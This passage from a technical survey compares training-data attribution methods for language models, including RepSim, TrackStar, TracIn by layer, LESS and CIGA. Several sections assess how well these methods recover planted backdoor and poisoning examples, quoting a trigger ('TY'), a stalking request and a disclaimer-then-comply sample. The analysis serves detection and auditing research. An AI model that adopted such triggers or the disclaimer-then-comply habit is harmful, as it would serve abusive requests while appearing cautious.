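The cosine of two joined vectors weights each half by its length, just as a whole-gradient cosine weights its layers. Suppose every hidden state has length 50 and every representation gradient has length 0.05. These are invented figures, but a gap of this kind is plausible because the averaged loss makes the gradient at any one token small. The weights are

- hidden state: 50² / (50² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.999999
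- gradient: 0.05² / (50² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.000001

Reversing the gradient, from a cosine of 1 to a cosine of −1, would change the joint score by only two millionths, so RepT would be RepSim with a different layer and token.

The published formula joins the two vectors without rescaling either half. But the experiments that tested the halves separately found that adding the gradient helped, which would be unlikely with weights like these. Either the lengths were much closer in practice or the calculation included a step that the formula omits. Anyone who reimplements RepT should print the two lengths first.

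Scaling both halves to length one would give them equal weight. It would also remove a dependence on answer length, since averaging the loss over more tokens shrinks the gradient half. Equal weight isn't necessarily the best choice, but the analyst would have chosen it deliberately.

### Would a plain text search find the planted examples?

For three of the four tasks, a simple text search would almost certainly find the planted examples. GPT-4o was told to put the wrong word in every answer when it wrote the false facts, so all 100 silver examples contain "Na". The query, which is the model's own false answer, contains it too. Searching the training answers for "Na" would find the whole planted set, with perhaps a few ordinary examples about chemistry. Searching for "Korea" would work nearly as well for the Canada error. In the backdoor data, every planted prompt starts with "TY", and the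 sample answers contain the sentence "You are stupid!"

The harmful examples share a style rather than a particular word. They have requests such as "Create a program that can be used to stalk and harass individuals" and answers that begin by agreeing to help. A text search would probably do well here, but it's harder to guess how well.

Li and colleagues did not compare RepT with a text search or RepSim. Without those baselines, RepT's near-perfect scores show only that it finds a group of examples that look alike, which a method that needs much less computation might also do. The earlier comparison of RepSim with influence functions also lacks a text search baseline. In that study's backdoor data, the sample answers to one trigger begin "Sure daddy!" and those to another begin "Okey!", so a text search might find them too.

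RepT's choice of token makes the question more pressing. The first answer token in the silver examples is usually a word like "The", and "Na" comes much later. At the last layer, the gradient at a token depends only on the prediction made there, so it would have no information about "Na". If RepT works at that layer, it must be largely by detecting questions about metals and elements. At a middle layer, the gradient can include effects on later tokens, because attention carries information forward.

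A better test would separate textual similarity from influence on the model. For example, the experimenter could add harmless examples that use the planted words, such as true statements about sodium, and plant the false fact in several different wordings. A good attribution method should still distinguish the planted examples from the harmless ones, which a text search would confuse.

The small number of candidates also makes these tests easy. Chang and colleagues tested how well TRAK finds sentences that state a given fact. With 300 wrong candidates per fact, it scored 0.401 on a scale where 1 means always ranking a correct sentence first. With 19.6 million candidates, it scored 0.001. Precision among 1,000 or 5,000 examples may be a poor guide to how well a method searches a full training corpus.

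### The tail-patch test

Instead of deciding in advance which examples are correct, an experimenter can measure what the retrieved examples do to the model. The tail-patch test of Chang and colleagues does this with one extra training step on a retrieved text z. If the step moves the finished model's weights from w to w_z, the text's score is

tail-patch(z) = p(answer | w_z) − p(answer | w)

A ranking's score is the average change over its top ten texts and all queries. Each text gets a separate step that starts from the original weights.

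Chang and colleagues ran the test with their 8-billion-parameter model on 5,415 facts, such as the country a college is in. The candidates were the 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences mentioned above, labeled by which facts they state. The table reports the tail-patch score next to two measures of whether a ranking finds the sentences that state a given fact. Mean reciprocal rank averages 1 divided by the position of the first correct sentence. Recall at 10 is the share of facts with a correct sentence in the top ten. BM25 is a standard search formula that scores a sentence by the words it shares with the query.

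| Ranking | Mean reciprocal rank | Recall at 10 | Tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences labelled as correct | – | – | +0.52% |
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | +0.41% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.064 | 0.114 | +0.35% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.266 | 0.358 | +0.65% |
| Cosine with curvature correction | 0.290 | 0.399 | +0.85% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.496 | +0.90% |

Scaling the gradients to unit length, which turns their dot product into cosine similarity, made more difference than any other single step. It quadrupled the mean reciprocal rank and nearly doubled the effect on the model. Examples ranked highly by the dot product affected the model less than those chosen by BM25, which doesn't use the model, while those ranked highly by the cosine affected it more. BM25 also fell between the two in the search of all 365 million training passages, with a score of +0.83%.

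BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding sentences that state the fact, but the sentences TrackStar chose changed the model more. Even the sentences labelled as correct raised the answer's probability by only 0.52%. Each method kept its advantage when Chang and colleagues reworded the questions in two other ways.

Some of TrackStar's results make sense on reflection. The top-ranked passage for a query about the native language of the Dutch writer Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema says that he was born in Amsterdam. It is harder to make sense of the podcast announcement retrieved for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit. For a query that the model had wrongly answered with "English", TrackStar retrieved a web page that repeats "Sorry, this entry is only available in" followed by lists of languages.

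Cosine similarity doesn't protect against such repetition. Suppose a passage has 100 token gradients of equal length. One points in the query's direction, and the rest are perpendicular to it and to one another. The passage's cosine with the query is then 1/√100, or 0.1. If 50 of the 100 point in the query's direction instead, the cosine is 0.99. A long article that states the fact once can therefore rank far below a page that repeats something loosely related.

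The tail-patch test measures the effect of seeing a text once more at the end of training, which may differ from the effect the text had the first time. If the model learned a fact from a text early on, seeing that text again may have no further effect. With TrackStar's texts, the probability of answers the model already got right rose by 0.69%, and the probability of those it got wrong rose by 1.42%.

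The optimiser may also contribute to cosine's large lead, which Chang and colleagues attribute to the longest gradients being mostly noise. They trained with Adafactor, which in its standard form caps the size of each update. A text with a very long gradient then can't move the weights much further than other texts can, so the direction of its gradient matters more than its length.

### Predicting the results of retraining

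The linear datamodelling score uses retraining, so it doesn't depend on one extra step. The experimenter draws many random subsets of the training data, all the same size, and trains a model on each. For a subset S, the attribution method predicts the result for query z′ by adding up its scores:

predicted(S) = Σ score(z, z′), summed over the examples z in S

The linear datamodelling score is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual results over all the subsets. For example, suppose the predictions for three subsets are 5, 2 and 1, but the model retrained on the first subset does best, followed by the third and then the second. The predictions put the second and third subsets in the wrong order, so the correlation is 0.5.

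The test adds up the method's scores, so their size matters as well as their order. This should make it harder than a test of the top ten for cosine scores, which ignore gradient length. Adding the same constant to every score makes no difference because all the subsets are the same size, so a high average cosine between hidden states isn't a handicap in itself.

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group, applied this test to GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model. The researchers drew 100 subsets, each containing half of the 232,585 Wikipedia excerpts, and trained five models on each to average out chance differences. The LoRIF method stores compressed gradients more compactly than LoGra, so it can keep more detail in the same space.

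Retraining OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data, would have cost too much, so they instead ran a tail-patch test on 1,000 of the model's own answers, searching 2.2 million fine-tuning examples. They took a single training step on the top eight examples together, so the figures aren't comparable with those of Chang and colleagues. They also asked the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate, from 1 to 5, how relevant each method's top example was to the query.

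| Ranking | Datamodelling score, GPT-2 | Relevance, OLMo | Tail-patch, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepSim | 0.010 | 2.83 | 0.144% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.058 | – | 0.411% |
| TrackStar | 0.262 | – | – |
| LoGra | 0.312 | 2.49 | 0.546% |
| LoRIF | 0.343 | 3.04 | 0.986% |

RepSim, which compared last-token states at the last layer by cosine similarity, retrieved examples that looked more relevant than LoGra's but had about a quarter as much effect on the model. LoGra's choices could look absurd, as when its top example for a question about groups of matrices was a request for Wonder Woman's Amazon Prime password. The relevance ratings cover only the first example while the tail-patch score covers eight, so the two measures don't cover exactly the same texts.

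The tail-patch test may suit gradient methods, because it takes a gradient step and these methods rank examples by the expected result of such a step. Li, Le and colleagues suspect something similar. But RepSim also did badly at predicting the results of full retraining, scoring 0.010, barely above zero. That score used only one layer, one token and one similarity measure, so another version of RepSim might do better.

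These results are hard to reconcile with RepSim's success on planted data unless the two kinds of test measure different things. Planted examples are both similar to the query and responsible for the model's behavior on it, so a method that finds similar texts and one that finds influential texts will both score well. In ordinary training data, the similar examples and the influential ones differ, and RepSim mostly finds the similar ones.

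The GPT-2 results are also evidence against the claim that the curvature correction makes little difference. LoGra and the dot product used gradients compressed to the same size, and the correction raised the score from 0.058 to 0.312. On this model at least, the damped inverse was far from a multiple of the identity matrix. LiSSA and the dot product may have scored similarly on Llama 2 because of LiSSA's approximation or the small LoRA setup.

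TrackStar scored lower than LoGra with the same storage. The formula that Li, Le and colleagues give for LoGra keeps the gradients' lengths, so this result fits the expectation that scaling gradients to unit length lowers performance when the scores are added up. But TrackStar also corrects for the optimiser and estimates curvature differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalising.

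They also measured the effect of removing single examples. They trained GPT-2 small on 1,024 excerpts, then retrained it without each of 50 randomly chosen excerpts in turn, and repeated the whole procedure with 50 random seeds. The Spearman correlation between scores and measured effects, computed within each query and then averaged, was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGra. LoRIF also did better in the datamodelling results, but even its scores leave much of the ranking unexplained.

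In an example that resembles a real audit, Li, Le and colleagues searched OLMo's fine-tuning data for texts that LoRIF and LoGra both ranked first for many queries and that RepSim didn't retrieve. One text contained a request for a hateful monologue, framed as fiction from an alternate reality, and an answer that raised safety concerns, added a disclaimer, and then complied. It ranked first for queries on other sensitive subjects, including the effects of verbal abuse and a case of legal negligence. The researchers suggest that the model learned from it a habit of adding a disclaimer and then complying.

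That would be a valuable find, and a text search would have missed it. However, a single example often ranks first for many queries because its gradient is long. The shared theme of sensitive subjects makes this explanation less likely here but doesn't rule it out. Ranking the training examples for the same queries by gradient cosine would be a quick check, and removing the example and retraining would settle the question.

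Comparing representations may still work if they are trained for the purpose. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) introduces AirRep, which trains an encoder to rank subsets of data by their measured effect on a model's predictions. On instruction-tuned language models, AirRep performed about as well as the best gradient methods and was nearly a hundred times more efficient at answering queries. A language model's own hidden states are not trained this way, so their similarity reflects influence only where similar texts happen to be the influential ones.

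## Deleting or filtering data by layer, then retraining

Experimenters can use retraining to compare layers as well as methods. They score the training examples with the gradients of one layer, delete the examples that the ranking picks out, retrain the model and measure the change, then repeat this for the next layer. Two papers did this and reached different conclusions. In *First is Better Than Last for Training Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) recommend the embedding layer. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, presented at ICLR 2026, Vitel and Chhabra favour the middle layers.

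Both papers mainly study classifiers, so "last layer" here means the classification head, the weights that turn the final hidden state into a score for each class.

### The cancellation ratio

Yeh and colleagues object to using the last layer because the gradients of different examples offset one another there. Suppose three training examples have gradients of 5, −4 and 1 on some weight. The first two can get large TracIn scores through that weight, but training hardly changes it because the three gradients sum to only 2. If this happens at many weights, a large share of the examples look influential, and the scores no longer identify the few that mattered.

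The cancellation ratio measures this for any set of weights W:

C(W) = Σ ‖∇_W ℓ(w, z)‖ / ‖ΔW‖

The sum runs over the training examples z, and ΔW is the change in W during training. If we ignore the learning rate, the ratio for the weight above is 10/2 = 5. The ratio is 1 when all the gradients point the same way, and it has no upper limit. It tends to grow with the size of the dataset, since n gradients of equal length in unrelated directions give a ratio of √n. Ratios from different datasets are therefore hard to compare.

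Yeh and colleagues expect more cancellation in late layers because those layers hold logic that all examples share. Every example uses the head's weights, and training on examples from different classes changes those weights in different directions. In the embedding layer, each word has its own row of weights, which changes only when an example contains that word.

In a small convolutional network that sorts AG News stories into four topics, the ratio was 1863, 2019, 3126 and 2966 from the first layer to the last. The layers with lower ratios also gave better rankings in the deletion test described below. A similar comparison left out the biases, which are numbers that a layer adds to its output whatever the input, so every example affects them. TracIn found more influential examples without the biases.

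The ratios are a weak explanation for a large difference between layers, because the last layer's ratio is only 1.6 times the first layer's and the third layer has the highest ratio. The average cosine between two examples' gradients is also hard to interpret. It was 0.035 in the first layer and 0.23 in the last, so examples overlap more in the last layer, as the shared-logic account predicts. But if the average keeps the signs, a higher value means that the gradients reinforce one another. For many gradients of equal length with an average cosine of c, the ratio at a single checkpoint is about 1/√c, which gives 5.3 for the first layer and 2.1 for the last. The argument needs the last layer to have the higher ratio, so the cosines support it only if they measure overlap regardless of sign.

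### Deletion curves

To test a ranking, Yeh and colleagues take one test example and delete the k training examples that most support its correct answer, called proponents. They retrain the model and record the change in its output for the correct class:

DEL₊(k) = output after deleting the top k proponents − output before

DEL₋(k) is the same quantity for opponents, the examples with the most negative scores. If the ranking is right, DEL₊ is well below zero and DEL₋ is well above it. Plotting either against k gives a deletion curve, and averaging over the values of k gives a single score. DEL₊ and DEL₋ measure outputs instead of losses because a few badly wrong predictions can dominate an average loss.

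The test takes an enormous amount of computing. For a dataset of toxic and non-toxic comments, the experiment used 40 test comments, ten values of k from 10 to 100, and ten retrainings for each deletion. With six methods, and both proponents and opponents to delete, this comes to 48,000 training runs of 10 to 20 minutes each, even though the model was a BERT with only two layers.

The table compares TracIn on the last layer with TracIn on the word embeddings. The middle column shows last-layer TracIn with hidden-state similarity replaced by TF-IDF, a measure of word overlap that gives rare words more weight. The MNLI task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

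| Data and model | Deleted | Last layer | Word overlap | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, BERT | proponents | −0.013 | −0.067 | −0.100 |
| | opponents | 0.023 | 0.063 | 0.149 |
| AG News, BERT | proponents | −0.021 | −0.090 | −0.166 |
| | opponents | 0.028 | 0.072 | 0.130 |
| MNLI, BERT | proponents | 0.006 | −0.004 | −0.198 |
| | opponents | 0.026 | 0.005 | 0.169 |
| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | proponents | 0.001 | −0.001 | −0.030 |
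| | opponents | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.033 |

Yeh and colleagues report a 4- to 10-fold gain over last-layer methods. On MNLI, deleting 60 examples chosen through the embeddings affected the prediction more than deleting 5,000 chosen through the last layer. The RoBERTa results are less convincing, because a last-layer influence function scored 0.023 for opponents, compared with 0.033 for the embeddings, and both figures have a standard deviation of 0.019.

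They also tried to correct 40 misclassified comments on which the model was unsure by deleting 50 training examples ranked as opponents of the correct answer and retraining. This fixed a mistake 73% of the time with the embedding ranking. With the last-layer influence function it did so 33% of the time, hardly more than the 30% fixed by chance when retraining on the unchanged data.

### What TracIn compares in the embedding layer

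An example's gradient in the embedding layer is zero for every word that the example doesn't contain. The dot product of two such gradients is therefore a sum over the words that both texts share:

score = Σ ∇_v ℓ(w, z) · ∇_v ℓ(w, z′), summed over shared words v

Here ∇_v is the part of the gradient for the embedding of word v. To save computation on long texts, another version keeps only the ten positions with the largest gradients in each text, and it did about as well as the full version.

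An analyst can break the sum down by word to see why an example scored as it did. One training comment labelled non-toxic contains both "too lazy to fix tags yourself" and "end it". Its score for a toxic test comment that calls someone "too lazy to remember anything" is −9.2, of which "lazy" accounts for −7.6. Its score for another toxic comment, which advises the reader to end their life, is −3.45, of which "end" accounts for −3.12.

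The similarity between word-embedding gradients depends on context as well as shared words, because the gradient reaches the embeddings through every later layer. Yeh and colleagues show this with the word "not" in MNLI. The sentences "I do not like him" and "I do not like to read", both of which follow from their premises, have a gradient similarity of 0.34 on "not". When one of them is compared with a text that uses "not only", the similarity is −0.05.

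Word overlap still explains much of the method's success on some data. On the toxic comments and AG News, TF-IDF alone closes about a third to more than half of the gap between the last layer and the embeddings. TF-IDF doesn't help at all on MNLI, probably because one negation can reverse the label of a sentence pair. The gradients must therefore be contributing something beyond word overlap on that dataset.

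An appendix gives another reason for the last layer's poor results. The final hidden state keeps too little of the input to show which texts are alike. The appendix also contains evidence for a third explanation, gradient length. One training comment was among the 20 strongest proponents or opponents for 39 of 40 test comments. On average, last-layer TracIn's top 100 examples had 49 in common with a ranking by the size of the training example's residual, which ignores the query, and only 22 in common with a ranking by hidden-state similarity.

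Hanawa and colleagues saw the same repetition in dot-product rankings, and switching to cosine largely removed it. None of the last-layer methods in the deletion test uses cosine. The test therefore shows that the embedding layer is better than the last layer for unnormalised scores, and the gap might be much smaller if both layers used cosine.

### Influence without shared content words

The score is a sum over shared words, so it would be zero for two texts with no words in common. This rarely happens, because BERT adds a start token and an end token to every input. The gradients on those two tokens also pass through all the later layers, so they can reflect the meaning of the whole text. For "I don't like him" and "She doesn't love to read", each with a matching premise, the similarity on the start and end tokens is 1.15. For "I don't like him" and a sentence about playing music, it is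 −0.05.

Yeh and colleagues tested this on the toxic comments by ranking only the 5,000 of the 50,000 training comments that shared the fewest words with the query. The embedding method scored −0.018 for proponents and 0.026 for opponents, compared with −0.006 and 0.010 for last-layer TracIn. When they removed the common tokens from the calculation, the embedding method's scores were about zero. Using only the start and end tokens gave −0.008 and 0.015, so other common tokens, such as punctuation, also seem to help.

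These results come from a model whose embeddings were frozen during training. When the embeddings could change, no method found examples whose deletion had the expected effect. The paper's explanation is that training can move the embeddings of two similar words apart, so what the model learns about one word no longer carries over to the other.

The frozen embeddings are a problem for the cancellation argument. Their weights never change, so ΔW is zero and the cancellation ratio is infinite, yet their gradients gave the best ranking in this test. TracIn's derivation doesn't cover them either, since no training step changed them. The embedding gradients seem to work here as a description of the text and its effect on the loss, whether or not the weights change.

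### Filtering mislabelled data

Vitel and Chhabra use retraining for a different task, finding bad labels. They took eight datasets from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and reduced each to two classes. They drew up to 4,500 training examples from each dataset and flipped 20% of the labels at random. They then used LoRA to fine-tune four models on this data, keeping the word embeddings frozen: RoBERTa-Large (24 layers), Llama-3.2 1B (16 layers), Qwen-2.5 1.5B (28 layers), and Mistral 7B (32 layers).

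They then used TracIn, gradient cosine and DataInf to score every training example against 500 validation examples, separately for the embeddings, four equal groups of layers and the head. For each ranking, they deleted the 30% of training examples with the lowest scores, retrained on the rest and recorded the best test accuracy. They repeated everything with ten random seeds.

The results can be compared with two baselines. One deletes 30% of the data at random. The other, which needs the true labels, deletes all the flipped examples plus randomly chosen clean examples equal to 10% of the data. On Mistral, average accuracy over the eight tasks is 73.6% for the first baseline and 81.9% for the second.

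### Whether cancellation predicts accuracy

Vitel and Chhabra confirm that the embeddings have the least cancellation. At one checkpoint, the average ratio was 2.2 in RoBERTa's embeddings, compared with 8.5 to 10.5 elsewhere in the model. In Mistral it was 3.5, compared with 15.6 to 20.5. This is partly because, if a word occurs in only one training example, its embedding has a single gradient and there is nothing to cancel it. The median ratio for individual embedding weights was about 1, though some had an infinite ratio, which the layer's average doesn't show.

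The ratio was a poor guide to accuracy after filtering. Within each part of each model, its Spearman correlation with accuracy lay between −0.3 and 0.3, while a useful warning sign would have a clearly negative correlation. Llama is the clearest counterexample. Its head had a ratio of 3.1, almost as low as the embeddings' 2.9, but gave the worst rankings with all three methods. Its first four layers had a higher ratio, 8.4, and gave some of the best rankings.

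They also prove that adding weights with heavy cancellation can improve a ranking. A small example shows how. Suppose a mislabelled example and a clean one have these gradients on two weights:

| | Mislabelled | Clean | Cancellation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Weight 2 | 5 | −4.99 | 999 |

For a validation example with gradient −1 on both weights, the dot products on weight 1 alone are −2 with the mislabelled example and 1 with the clean one, a gap of 3. With both weights they are −7 and 5.99, a gap of almost 13. Adding the weight with extreme cancellation makes the two examples much easier to tell apart, because their gradients on it point in opposite directions.

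Under the theorem, the gap grows for at least one validation example. This refutes a rule of always dropping weights with heavy cancellation, but it doesn't show how often dropping them would be a mistake. If the validation gradient on weight 2 were 0.3, the scores would be −0.5 and −0.497, and the gap would almost vanish. Vitel and Chhabra acknowledge that such cases exist.

The theorem also uses the absolute gap between scores, so a reversed order counts as an improvement. With a validation gradient of 1 on weight 2, the mislabelled example scores 3 and the clean one −3.99. The gap grows from 3 to about 7, but a filter would now delete the clean example. The case against the ratio therefore rests on the retraining results, and the proof adds little to it.

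### Which layers filtered best

The table gives the best part of each model when the scores are averaged. The win rate in brackets is the share of comparisons with other parts, on the same dataset and seed, in which that part led to higher accuracy. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Model | DataInf | TracIn | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 18–23 (0.55) | embeddings (0.54) | 12–17 (0.56) |
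| Llama-3.2 1B | 4–7 (0.58) | 4–7 (0.54) | 0–3 and 4–7 (0.53) |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0–6 and 14–20 (0.49) | 7–13 (0.57) | 14–20 (0.61) |
| Mistral 7B | 8–15 (0.60) | 0–7 (0.61) | 0–7 (0.60) |

The best layers were late in RoBERTa (except with TracIn), around the middle in Qwen, and early to middle in Mistral. Many of the margins were small. On Qwen, DataInf had win rates of 0.48 or 0.49 in the first three groups of layers, and on Mistral, the embeddings nearly matched the early layers for cosine. The head's poor results were much clearer, with a win rate of at most 0.22 for every method and model except DataInf on RoBERTa. On Mistral, using the best parts of the model led to accuracy 10 to 15% higher than using the worst, which was usually the head.

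These results contradict the paper's title. With averaged scores, the embeddings matched or beat the head on all four models. They were the best choice for TracIn on RoBERTa, the combination closest to the experiments of Yeh and colleagues. Vitel and Chhabra do show that on larger models, another part of the network usually beats both the embeddings and the head.

On Llama, no method clearly beat deleting examples at random. Random deletion had a win rate of 0.64 against all the other configurations, and the best of them reached 0.65. Many mislabelled examples had low scores, as they should, but many others had high scores, so the filter kept them. Even when a filter removed a large share of the mislabelled examples, accuracy didn't improve, perhaps because the filter also removed clean examples that the model needed.

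Vitel and Chhabra report an exception in an appendix. They took scores from only one of the small matrices that LoRA adds, the B matrix beside the attention value weights in layer 8 or 9 of Llama. Deleting examples by these scores, using cosine similarity and the voting rule described below, beat random deletion, with p-values of 0.009 and 0.007. But they chose those two layers because scores from them caught the most flipped labels, and they compared 18 variants, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Scores from the same B matrices also caught the most bad labels in the other models, so these matrices are a reasonable first choice.

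### Averaging, ranking and voting

An attribution method that uses several layers and many validation examples produces one list of scores for every pair of the two. The usual approach is to average the lists. The alternatives that Vitel and Chhabra propose are to add up each example's positions, or to hold a vote in which only the lowest-scoring examples in each list get anything. Suppose four lists give these scores to a mislabelled example m and three clean ones, and that one example has to go:

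| Example | List 1 | List 2 | List 3 | List 4 | Mean | Sum of positions | Votes (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | −8 | −7 | 9 | 8 | 0.5 | 10 | 2 |
| c | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | −1.5 | 7 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| e | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 13 | 0 |

Position 1 is the lowest score in a list. The mean and the sum of positions both select c for deletion, because m's high scores in two lists offset its low scores in the others. The vote selects m, because high scores don't subtract votes.

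The effect on Mistral was large. Random deletion gave an average accuracy of 73.6 over the eight tasks, calculated from Vitel and Chhabra's results for each task.

| Scores from | Mean | Rank | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, embeddings | 74.2 | 74.1 | 77.6 |
| TracIn, layers 0–7 | 75.2 | 74.0 | 78.6 |
| TracIn, head | 70.2 | 70.6 | 77.7 |
| TracIn, all layers | 70.2 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| Cosine, all layers | 72.4 | 73.4 | 69.8 |

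Deleting data by TracIn scores averaged over all layers, a common default, worked worse than deleting data at random. Combining the same scores by voting closed more than half of the gap to the baseline that knows the true labels. Voting also moved TracIn on the head from 12th to joint first among all configurations. With voting, the head and the embeddings performed almost equally well, so on this model, whether the first or last layers work better depends mostly on how one combines the scores.

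The improvement on the head must come from how voting combines the 500 validation examples, because the head is only one layer and there are no layers to combine. Voting probably helps because, unlike ranking, it counts only low scores. Ignoring validation examples that the model gets wrong can't explain the improvement, since ranking does that too and barely helped the head. A mislabelled example has a large residual and a long gradient, so it can score very low for validation examples of one class and very high for those of the other. This fits the score distributions, where TracIn often put many flipped examples at both ends of the ranking.

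The same reasoning would explain why voting made cosine scores worse in most parts of Mistral. Cosine discards gradient length, which is the main thing that makes a mislabelled example stand out, and on Mistral many flipped examples had cosine scores in the middle of the range. But voting worked well with cosine in the selected Llama matrices.

Voting requires choosing k, the number of examples that get votes in each list. Vitel and Chhabra set k to 30% of the training data, the same share they delete. On Qwen, values between 10% and 50% worked best for TracIn and DataInf, while cosine did worst at about 50% and improved above that.

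Li and colleagues averaged over all layers in the experiments behind the claim that influence functions fail on large language models. Vitel and Chhabra argue that choosing better layers and a better way of combining them could improve the results. That is plausible, but the results for the head suggest that much of the benefit comes from having many validation examples. An auditor who starts from a single bad answer has only one example, so the votes can come only from different layers.

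### How far the layers agree

Vitel and Chhabra also correlated the scores that different layers gave to the same training examples. The layers fell into early, middle and late groups, with similar scores within each group and weak correlations between groups. DataInf agreed closely with TracIn in the late layers, and cosine similarity agreed little with either.

Two layers can order the clean examples differently and still both put many mislabelled ones near the bottom, so weak agreement between the layers doesn't mean that one of their lists is useless. In Qwen, the examples with flipped labels ranked lowest on average in layers 15 to 20, although a few stayed near the top throughout.

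Finding the best layer by retraining is too slow for most users, so Vitel and Chhabra propose a faster measure, the noise detection rate. It is the share of flipped examples that fall in the 30% of training data marked for deletion. A random ranking would score 30% on average, and a perfect one 100%. With averaged scores, the rate's correlation with accuracy after retraining was between 0.4 and 0.7. With voting, it was between 0.5 and 0.9 for TracIn and DataInf, but only 0.2 for cosine on Llama and 0.4 on Mistral.

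The measure requires knowing which labels are wrong. Someone with a real dataset could flip a few labels on purpose, compute the rate for each layer, and use the layer that catches the most. But randomly flipped labels may be easier to find than real mistakes, which tend to occur on ambiguous examples. The rate also counts only the bad examples that a filter removes, not the value of the good ones, which may be why it predicts accuracy imperfectly.

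### One query or a whole validation set

The two experiments ask different questions, so their results conflict less than the titles suggest.

| | Yeh and colleagues | Vitel and Chhabra |
|---|---|---|
| Scored against | one test example | 500 validation examples |
| Deleted | 10 to 100 of 50,000 examples (up to 5,000 on MNLI) | 30% of up to 4,500 examples |
| Measured | output for that test example | accuracy on other test examples |
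| Wrong labels | only those already in the data | 20%, flipped at random |
| Word embeddings | trained, except in the test without shared words | frozen |

Shared words are more useful for a single query than for 500 validation examples, where the effects of particular words largely average out. A comment that contains "lazy" can strongly affect the prediction for another comment that contains it, and the embedding gradients capture this directly. Examples with randomly flipped labels also have no vocabulary in common, so a method gains little from being sensitive to words.

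The frozen embeddings may also have put the first layer at a disadvantage in Vitel and Chhabra's experiments. Trainable embeddings store part of what the model learns from an example, and TracIn measures that part. When the embeddings are frozen, everything the model learns goes into other weights. Repeating the filtering experiment with trainable embeddings could show how much this matters.

Neither paper retrained a model that writes text. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the last layer may do better in such models, since a state used to predict the next word keeps more detail than one used only to separate a few classes. Vitel and Chhabra ran a smaller test on Qwen and Mistral with grammar and mathematics problems, checking whether each layer gave high scores to training examples of the same kind as the query. Early layers did worst, the last layers usually did less well than those before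 them, and the best results tended to come from around layers 20 to 24. On Mistral, those layers come well after the ones that worked best for finding bad labels.

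## Choosing fine-tuning data: middle layers and answer format

Developers also use attribution scores to decide what to train a model on next. In targeted data selection, they have a large pool of fine-tuning examples and a few examples of a task they want the model to do better. They rank the pool by similarity to the task examples, fine-tune the model on the highest-ranked ones, and measure its score on the task. They then compare that score with the score of a second model, fine-tuned on the same number of randomly chosen examples, to see how much the ranking helped.

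Xia and colleagues designed LESS for this purpose. They used it to select from a pool of about 270,000 instructions with answers for three target tasks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), TyDi QA (questions about a passage, in nine languages) and BBH (reasoning puzzles with worked solutions). Each task has subtasks, such as TyDi QA's nine languages, with one to five examples each. LESS averages the gradients of each subtask's examples, scores every pool example against each average with its weighted sum of cosines, and keeps each pool example's highest score. An example therefore ranks high if it suits even one subtask. The top 5% of the pool becomes the training set.

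The table shows the scores of Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning.

| Training data | MMLU | TyDi QA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| Top 5% by BM25 | 47.6 | 52.7 | 39.8 |
| Top 5% by last-layer hidden states | 45.0 | 46.8 | 36.7 |
| Top 5% by LESS | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| Whole pool | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |

Selecting by hidden states was worse than selecting at random on all three tasks. Xia and colleagues' results are more mixed than their claim that LESS beats random selection by 2 to 5 points on every model and task. On Llama-2-13B, the gain on MMLU was only 0.6 points.

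These scores are weak evidence about the order of individual examples, because each score is for a group of about 13,500 examples and many different rankings could produce equally good groups. An auditor who reads the top ten needs stronger evidence that those examples are ranked correctly.

### Gradients against hidden states

Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, compared LESS gradients with an average of hidden states that gives later tokens more weight and with a separate text-embedding model, using cosine similarity for all three. They split the pool into ten groups by distance from the target examples and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each group.

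With gradients, the closer groups reliably led to a lower loss on the target examples. With hidden states or text embeddings, closeness was only weakly related to loss, and in some cases the farthest group had the lowest loss. This fits the GPT-2 retraining results, where RepSim barely predicted how a model's outputs would change.

A lower loss didn't always mean a better score. Among models trained on the closest group, selecting examples with text embeddings gave better scores than selecting with gradients on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher loss. When Nayak and colleagues compared training sets of up to 10,000 examples, gradients did best on three of the five tasks, but random selection often caught up as the sets grew. With a different pool of examples, hidden states and text embeddings matched or beat gradients on task scores, so a selection method's advantage may not carry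 over to new data.

### CIGA's single layer

LESS compares gradients from every layer that has LoRA matrices. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) found in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* that trivial rewording of the target examples can change much of what such a method selects. Their alternative, CIGA, uses one layer, chosen because its gradients are large and change little when the wording changes.

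"Content-invariant" means the selection should stay the same when the target examples change in wording or layout but not in content. To measure this, Gu and colleagues wrote five templates for each task. For school mathematics, one template begins "Solve the following math problem" and another "Work through the problem and give the answer".

CIGA computes the Adam update for every version of every target example after a short warm-up run, then calculates two numbers for each layer. The first, μ, is the average length of the updates. The second, σ, measures how far the updates for different versions of the same example lie from their mean. CIGA converts both to z-scores, which give a layer's distance from the average over all layers in standard deviations. The layer's score is

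S = z(μ) − 0.7 z(σ)

The layer with the highest score wins. Here is how this works for an invented model with three layers:

| Layer | μ | σ | z(μ) | z(σ) | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.22 | −0.93 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.46 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.22 | 1.39 | 0.25 |

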